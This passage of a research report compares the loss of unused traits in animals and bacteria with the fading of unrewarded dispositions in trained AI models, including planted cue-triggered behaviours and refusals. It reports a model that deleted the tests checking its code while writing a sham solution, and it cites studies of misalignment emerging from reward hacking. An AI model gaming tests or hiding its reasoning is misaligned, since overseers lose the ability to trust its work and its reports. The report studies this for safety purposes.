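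These numbers support a weaker conclusion. If half the applications deserve approval under the rule, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so without its reasoning the model lost between 37 and 52 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may be due to the format, but some of the reasoning may still have been useful. A better test would keep the format and swap in the reasoning from a different application. If the answers stayed correct, the content of the reasoning would not be affecting them.

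Other observations fit the proposal without proving it. In the loan experiments, models came to mention the deciding factor more often if mentioning it had correlated with correct answers early in training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. In an OpenAI experiment, a model could earn reward by deleting the tests that checked its code, but training penalised it for writing about this plan. It ended up writing a long apparent attempt at the problem and then deleting the tests anyway. Under the proposal, the attempt is a leftover from when the model tried to solve such problems. One commenter objected that this case involves a penalty on the reasoning itself, and guessed that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training rewarded only results and penalised length.

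A length penalty is the counterpart of a constitutive cost, because the model pays it every time it reasons. Suppose a model reasons with probability *p* and otherwise answers at once, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Let *D* be the average reward with reasoning minus the average reward without it. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the log-odds of reasoning by

η × *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*.

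If reasoning doesn't improve the answers and length isn't penalised, *D* is zero and reasoning is neutral. A penalty of 0.0001 per token on 500 tokens of useless reasoning makes *D* equal to −0.05, so reasoning becomes rarer. In the loan task, however, the model was at first at least 18 points less accurate without reasoning, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.00036 per token for immediate answers to earn more reward from the start.

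The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also matters. A model that reasons 999 times in 1,000 almost never skips the reasoning, so training has few chances to reward skipping it. Selection likewise cannot remove a habit from deer that all share it. Training can still gradually shorten the reasoning, because its length varies between attempts.

Developers already use such penalties. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that aim to cut redundant steps without losing accuracy, including some that adjust the penalty as the model's accuracy changes. But the claim that a penalty would remove vestigial reasoning is still a prediction, and *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports no experiment on it. It also advises against the penalty, because a model could learn to compress its reasoning into text that people cannot read. The discussion below the post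 adds that a model trained this way on the loan task would probably write no reasoning, so people would lose even an unreliable record of how it used to decide.

### Planted and spontaneous behaviours

The planted behaviours in these experiments may be a poor guide to the dispositions that ordinary training produces. Researchers chose mostly rare cues and gave the model many examples of one narrow response, which probably kept the behaviour fairly separate from everything else the model does. A habit such as flattering users or cheating on tests arises from many varied situations. Later training is more likely to trigger it and so expose it to correction, but the habit may also share more weights with useful behaviour, which could protect it. A model that had learned by itself to misbehave only when unobserved would resemble the planted cases more closely.

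OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a disposition that was not tied to a specific cue. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 artificial documents in which AI systems chose harmful actions, and another on as many documents in which they behaved well. A third copy saw neither set. All three then received reasoning training on maths, coding and question answering, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the copies still differed in the expected order, though less than in the earlier experiment by Tice and colleagues that this one followed. On more realistic conversations and tasks, the harmful and harmless documents produced no consistent difference.

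The harmful disposition was therefore much less durable than a typical planted cue, but the comparison is loose. The documents described other AI systems' choices rather than training the model to act in a particular way, so the disposition may never have been strong outside those questions.

A closer test would use misbehaviour that nobody planted. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, studied models that became misaligned in some respects after learning to exploit flaws in their training rewards, and published saved versions of those models. Researchers could train these versions further on ordinary tasks where the exploits no longer work, and measure how quickly each kind of misbehaviour fades.

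## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Animals, bacteria and neural networks have all lost some traits that stopped being useful and kept others. The table compares the main cases, starting with animals and bacteria.

| Trait or behaviour | What stopped rewarding it | Outcome | Time | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavefish eyes | Darkness | Lost, though embryos still begin to build them | Up to about 190,000 generations, on recent estimates | Selection against eyes, then mutation and drift, in unknown shares |
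| Spores in *Bacillus*, rich food | Cells never needed to survive a famine | Lost in all five populations | Under 6,000 generations | Mutation alone in four populations, with help from selection in the fifth |
| Spores in *Bacillus*, short regular famines | Fresh food always returned | Declined | About 40 generations | Selection against making spores |
| Ribose use in *E. coli* | Glucose was the only sugar | Lost in all 12 populations | Under 2,000 generations | Frequent deletions that also improved growth |
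| Growth of *E. coli* on other foods | Glucose was the only sugar | Declined mainly in strains with a high mutation rate | 50,000 generations | Mutation accumulation |
| Quolls' fear of predator scent | An island without dingoes or cats | Lost | 13 generations | Probably selection against wariness |
| Woylies' defences | Fences that kept out foxes and cats | Weaker in one haven, little changed in another where a native predator remained | 11 and 7 years | Unclear, and possibly experience rather than genes |
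| Ground squirrels' defences against snakes | Snakes disappeared | Behaviour kept, venom resistance almost lost | 70,000 years | Possibly shared nerve circuits or a remaining use |
| Input rows for tokens that never appear | No training text contained the tokens | Shrank to almost nothing | One pretraining run | Weight decay |
| General rule for modular addition | Researchers removed most of the questions | Lost if too few questions remained | Continued training | Memorised answers needed smaller weights |
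| In-context learning in small networks | Another method gave the same answers | Faded | Millions of steps | Competition with the other method |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Fine-tuning on harmless data | Weakened in most models | As few as 25 steps | Interference from a reward for complying |
| Safe choices learned from pretraining documents | Post-training on other topics | Mostly kept | Over 2 million example conversations | Later training did little to oppose them |
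| Planted behaviours with a rare cue | Later text without the cue | Kept at first, then slowly weakened | Thousands of steps | Ordinary text barely activates them |
| Written reasoning that no longer helps | Reward depends only on the answer | Partly kept | Unknown | Nothing penalised its length |

Times in one half of the table can't be converted to times in the other, because a training step has no fixed equivalent in generations. The table also can't show how likely an unused trait is to disappear, since researchers often study a trait because something striking happened to it. The two halves come from separate research, so the comparison between them is this report's inference.

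*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes close to applying relaxed selection to AI. It models an agent that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct, and whose copies multiply only when they choose what the environment rewards. It cites a finding by Lo and Zhao that costly aligned behaviour disappears from a population, replaced by less aligned variants, unless selection keeps rewarding it. In biological terms, this is relaxed selection on a trait with a constitutive cost. The paper's own experiments, however, involve reversed selection, because they reward the opposite of what the agent has learned.

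### What the two kinds of case share

A trait that reduces fitness disappears faster than a neutral one, as the ability to use ribose did in *E. coli*. In a field example cited by Lahti and colleagues, white campion, a wildflower, escaped its herbivores and parasites, then evolved weaker defences and grew and reproduced more. In a network, the penalty on a method that the data still require matters only relative to the penalty on its rivals. Weight decay removed the rule for modular addition because memorised answers needed smaller weights, and in another experiment a moderate weight penalty preserved in-context learning because its rival needed larger ones. A disposition that nothing rewards is more vulnerable, since it can shrink without any rival to replace it.

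**Lack of use.** Behaviours that nothing triggers tend to last, because neither selection nor the gradient acts on them much, although in animals mutation still damages the genes behind them. The cave form of the molly, another fish, for example, lives in complete darkness and has evolved smaller eyes, but in a lit laboratory it can still see and chooses mates by sight. The island quolls are the exception in the table, perhaps because their response to scent was part of a general wariness they showed every night.

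**Shared machinery.** When a useful trait and an unused one share genes or weights, selection on the useful trait protects the unused one if both need those genes or weights in the same state, and damages it if they don't. In a model that used one table for both input and output, the rows for tokens absent from training stayed a normal size, whereas training a model to comply with harmless requests weakened its refusals. Two useless traits can also be lost together. Lahti and colleagues point out that the same genes control the cavefish's eyes and the cavities in the skull around them. Both are useless in the dark, so any disadvantage of one also causes selection against the other. Similarly, training a language model to ignore the cue for switching to German also stopped the cue for French from working.

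**Weak continued pressure.** A trait may survive on much less selection than originally produced it. In one haven, woylies that lived with a single native predator kept most of their defences. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) presents a model of the same effect in training. Each pattern that a network has learned has a strength *w*, which would reach θ if the pattern were fully learned. At each step the strength becomes

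(1 − *d*) × [*w* + η*x*(θ − *w*)],

where *d* is the share of strength lost to forgetting, *x* is 1 if the step's data contain the pattern and 0 otherwise, and η is the share of the remaining gap that one exposure closes. If the pattern appears with probability *p* at each step, and *d* and η*p* are small, its average strength settles at about

θ × η*p* / (η*p* + *d*).

The pattern therefore keeps half its strength when η*p* equals *d*. Suppose each exposure closes 1 per cent of the gap, and forgetting comes only from weight decay at the pretraining settings used earlier, so *d* is 0.00001. One exposure in a thousand steps then maintains half the strength, and one in a hundred maintains 91 per cent. But if interference removes 1 per cent of the strength per step, even an exposure at every step maintains only half.

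This model treats patterns as independent, so it leaves out any way that shared weights might protect or damage them. It also has no equivalent of the threshold at 1/*N*, below which selection in a population hardly matters. In the model, halving a small *p* roughly halves the strength that survives, however small *p* is.

### How training differs from evolution

Because mutation also damages unused genes, the number of generations since a neutral trait was last useful helps to predict whether it has been lost. Gradient updates don't change unused weights, so whether a disposition disappears should depend less on how long it has gone unrewarded than on how much the new training data uses the same weights. Training can also strengthen an unrewarded disposition if changes to those shared weights happen to favour it, whereas random mutations mostly damage a trait as complicated as an eye.

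*Pruning as Evolution* (2026) describes neurons that become less active during training, so their gradients shrink and their influence fades. It compares this to extinction. The comparison is imperfect because the data can't further damage a neuron that no longer receives a gradient.

A second difference is that a population contains many versions of a trait at once, while ordinary training updates one model. The quolls could change within 13 generations because some founders probably already carried genes for less fear. In training, the gradient changes the model directly, so a suitable variant doesn't have to exist beforehand. The supply of variants limits how fast a population can lose a trait, but it doesn't limit fine-tuning in the same way.

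Variants also protect a population against a change in what the environment rewards. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent, and all copies of the agent in a generation face the same environment. Copies that make the wrong choice leave no descendants, so a lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 per cent of its copies finish the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although each copy then has only a 68 per cent chance of being right. A single model can imitate this to some extent, because it may answer the same request in different ways. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer that the model rarely gives, but not one that it never gives.

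Sexual reproduction also mixes parents' genes, so selection can act on one gene largely apart from its neighbours. A model has no such mixing, so in this respect it resembles the asexual bacteria that lost the ability to make spores when fast-growing cells took over.

Something like genetic drift does occur when a developer chooses between saved versions of a model. Saved versions of OLMo3 differed widely in how well they later resisted attacks, although their accuracy on ordinary tests had stayed stable. A developer who chose between them by those test scores would get a more resistant or a less resistant version largely by chance. Resistance could be lost through that choice, without any gradient against refusals.

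Weight decay is also a poor equivalent of the energy an eye uses. In the usual dense design, a network performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are, so an unused disposition takes no extra computation. Written reasoning is an exception, because every extra token takes computation. Weight decay depends only on the size of the weights, so an elaborate disposition built from small weights may persist more easily than a simple one built from large weights.

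Selection against an unused organ weakens as the organ shrinks, so a vestige can remain, whereas weight decay keeps removing the same fraction of an unused weight for as long as training continues.

Developers can deliberately restore the pressure that maintained a disposition, whereas in nature such pressure returns only by chance. People already manage selection both to remove traits and to keep them. Lahti and colleagues mention stopping the use of antibiotics so that bacteria lose their resistance, and trying to prevent animals in captive breeding programmes from losing their defences. Developers likewise want a planted behaviour to fade and refusals to last, so they need to know which kinds of training weaken a disposition and which preserve it.

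Brennan and colleagues tested whether continued training on old examples maintains old conduct. They trained small networks to predict which action the environment would reward in 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never rewarded finishing the task at the expense of the rule. After about 139 exposures to each situation, every later example rewarded finishing the task. Networks trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four of these later exposures per situation. A network that kept training on examples from its whole history broke it 12 per cent of the time after 21 later exposures per situation.

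This resembles migration from a population in which the trait is still useful. Lahti and colleagues suggest that it could slow the loss of a trait, though they know of no definitive case. The result may not carry over to large models, because these networks were tiny and had only two actions. Restoring the pressure also requires the developer to know what the old training covered. Gaps in coverage may be why adding more safety examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data did not visibly help.

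Finally, a developer can bring back an earlier model. Biologists can thaw an ancestral bacterium or hatch water fleas from old eggs, but a wild population that has lost its defences usually has no such reserve. Anyone with a saved copy of a model can reverse almost any loss, but doing so discards everything the model has learned since. With LoRA, the developer can remove the added weights. The practical risk is that nobody notices a lost disposition before releasing the model. The training loss may not show it, as it did not when in-context learning faded.

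### Evolution as a model of training

The wider dispute over whether evolution is a good model of training is partly mathematical. Under some conditions, selection on average takes the same steps as gradient descent. Suppose a parent's genome is a list of numbers *w*, and it has two offspring with genomes *w* + *a* and *w* + *b*. The changes *a* and *b* are random, very small and equally likely in every direction, with a variance of σ² in each number. One offspring becomes the next parent, and the chance that it is the first one is

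½ + *c* × (fitness of the first − fitness of the second),

where *c* measures the strength of selection. For very small changes, the difference in fitness is the gradient of fitness, *g*, multiplied number by number with *a* − *b* and summed. Averaging over all possible changes gives an expected step of 2*c*σ²*g*. The lineage moves uphill in fitness on average, just as gradient descent moves downhill in loss.

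The derivation assumes a fixed measure of fitness, a genome of continuous numbers and fixed length, tiny mutations with no preferred direction, one parent at a time and no exchange of genes. Real natural selection does not fully meet any of these conditions. The result can extend to a larger population if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises, or if genes mix so thoroughly that the population never splits into species. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) also describes a class of evolutionary algorithms that are equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limit.

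Critics object that evolution and AI training are not equivalent just because their average steps match. The length of the step depends on how selection works. If the fitter offspring always wins, for instance, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one. Random mutations also differ from the noise of training batches, and a population spread over a complicated landscape would tend to split into separate groups. Defenders reply that optimisers such as Adam also rescale steps, and that the form of the noise is a minor detail.

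The noise matters a lot for relaxed selection, because random mutations also change the numbers that fitness doesn't depend on, while gradient descent leaves them as they were. The two procedures therefore favour the same changes to the numbers that affect fitness, but differ in what happens to the rest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use evolution to make a different point. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. They conclude that developers who train a system for one goal should not expect it to pursue that goal. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist counters that people were selected for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding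 disease, and still do much the same things. Described that way, selection produced roughly what it favoured.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution and training act on different things. Animals learn throughout their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits in the next generation. Training changes the learned abilities directly. This difference may partly explain why a few safety examples restored refusals in language models, while training the island quolls failed to restore their fear of dingo scent.

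Selective breeding is a closer comparison in some ways, because a breeder chooses both the environment and the trait to reward. Dogs are friendly to people largely because people bred them to be. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, and offers selective breeding as a biological parallel. The pessimist in the dialogue points out that breeding can still go wrong. When researchers selected insects for small groups, the insects began eating larvae, and hens selected for laying the most eggs in a coop bullied their neighbours. The optimist replies that these breeders had not thought carefully about what they were rewarding, and that training gives far more detailed guidance, with billions of examples of the right output instead of a single count of offspring.

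Breeding also relaxes selection on traits the breeder ignores, as Romanes noticed in the wings of farmyard birds. A developer who trains a model for one purpose similarly relaxes selection on every disposition that the new data leave out, so the comparison with breeding is less reassuring about old dispositions than about new ones.

Another objection is that the traits natural selection favours keep changing. Some bacteria kill competitors by making a toxin, and make an antidote to protect themselves. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin only wastes energy, and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, after which making both becomes an advantage again. High fitness means having whichever traits are favoured at the time, so people never had a single goal to abandon. A developer can reward the same thing throughout training, and should therefore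 get a system that pursues it more closely than any organism pursues the spread of its genes.

However, the warning does not depend on a constant goal. Drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't determine which actions people will take. People with these drives put up with smallpox for thousands of years, then eradicated it once they understood how. A model with similarly abstract drives could act in ways it never did in training, even if the reward had never changed.

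Both sides have a point, but even if developers can hold the goal constant, they generally don't when they train language models. A typical model goes through pretraining, training on conversations, reinforcement learning and often a customer's fine-tuning, each with different data and rewards. The bacterial toxin shows what such changes can lead to, since each loss removes the reason to keep the next trait. The dispute is mostly about what selection produces, but a model that acquired exactly the intended disposition could still lose it at the next stage.

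### Is an unrewarded disposition lost or safe?

Training may not remove a disposition that is no longer rewarded. Removal requires a process that causes it, such as mutation for an unused gene or weight decay for the input row of an absent token. A short fine-tuning run may have no comparable process, which is why planted behaviours can survive it. The disposition may also still be rewarded indirectly, because it shares weights with something useful or helps with a task the developer has overlooked. Removal can also take longer than the training run. A loss that needs 50 million steps will not happen in a run of 5,000, even if it would certainly happen eventually.

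The opposite argument is that a disposition should be safe from loss if no training example depends on it, because the gradient does not change it. This is exactly true of the idealised learner that Brennan and colleagues analyse, which keeps a separate count of rewards for each situation. If a situation never arises, its count does not change, and the learner's behaviour there stays the same however much it learns elsewhere.

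Their networks did not behave this way. In one test, a network first learned to break the rule everywhere and then trained on what people reward, one situation at a time, without replay. Its rate of rule-breaking in the 60 situations fell below 10 per cent within about 30 examples. On average, only about 12 of those would have come from the 60 situations, so most of the improvement occurred in situations that had not yet come up. The change was welcome here, but fine-tuning on harmless requests has a similar effect that is unwelcome, since learning to comply in one kind of situation weakens refusals in another.

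A disposition that has barely weakened on average may still be unsafe if a single violation does serious harm. In the idealised learner, a rule learned over 1,000 exposures takes about 1,000 opposing exposures to reverse, meaning that the agent then breaks it half the time. But if an evaluator checks one decision per exposure, at least one violation is more likely than not by the 37th opposing exposure. If the model runs as 100 copies and the evaluator checks every decision, the same formula gives about the fourth. These figures are for reversed selection, but the point applies to any disposition that weakens gradually.

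Biologists can check whether an apparently useless trait is still useful by looking for selection on the genes behind it. Lahti and colleagues cite *Cuscuta*, a parasitic plant whose photosynthesis genes appear to be under strong selection against damage, although it takes its food from other plants. Developers could run a similar check by training a copy of a model to drop a disposition and comparing its loss on the new data with the original's. A higher loss would suggest that the data still reward the disposition, or that removing it damaged something else. If the loss were the same, developers would still have to fine-tune the original on the new data and test it at intervals to see whether the disposition disappears, because equal loss shows only that the data don't reward keeping it.
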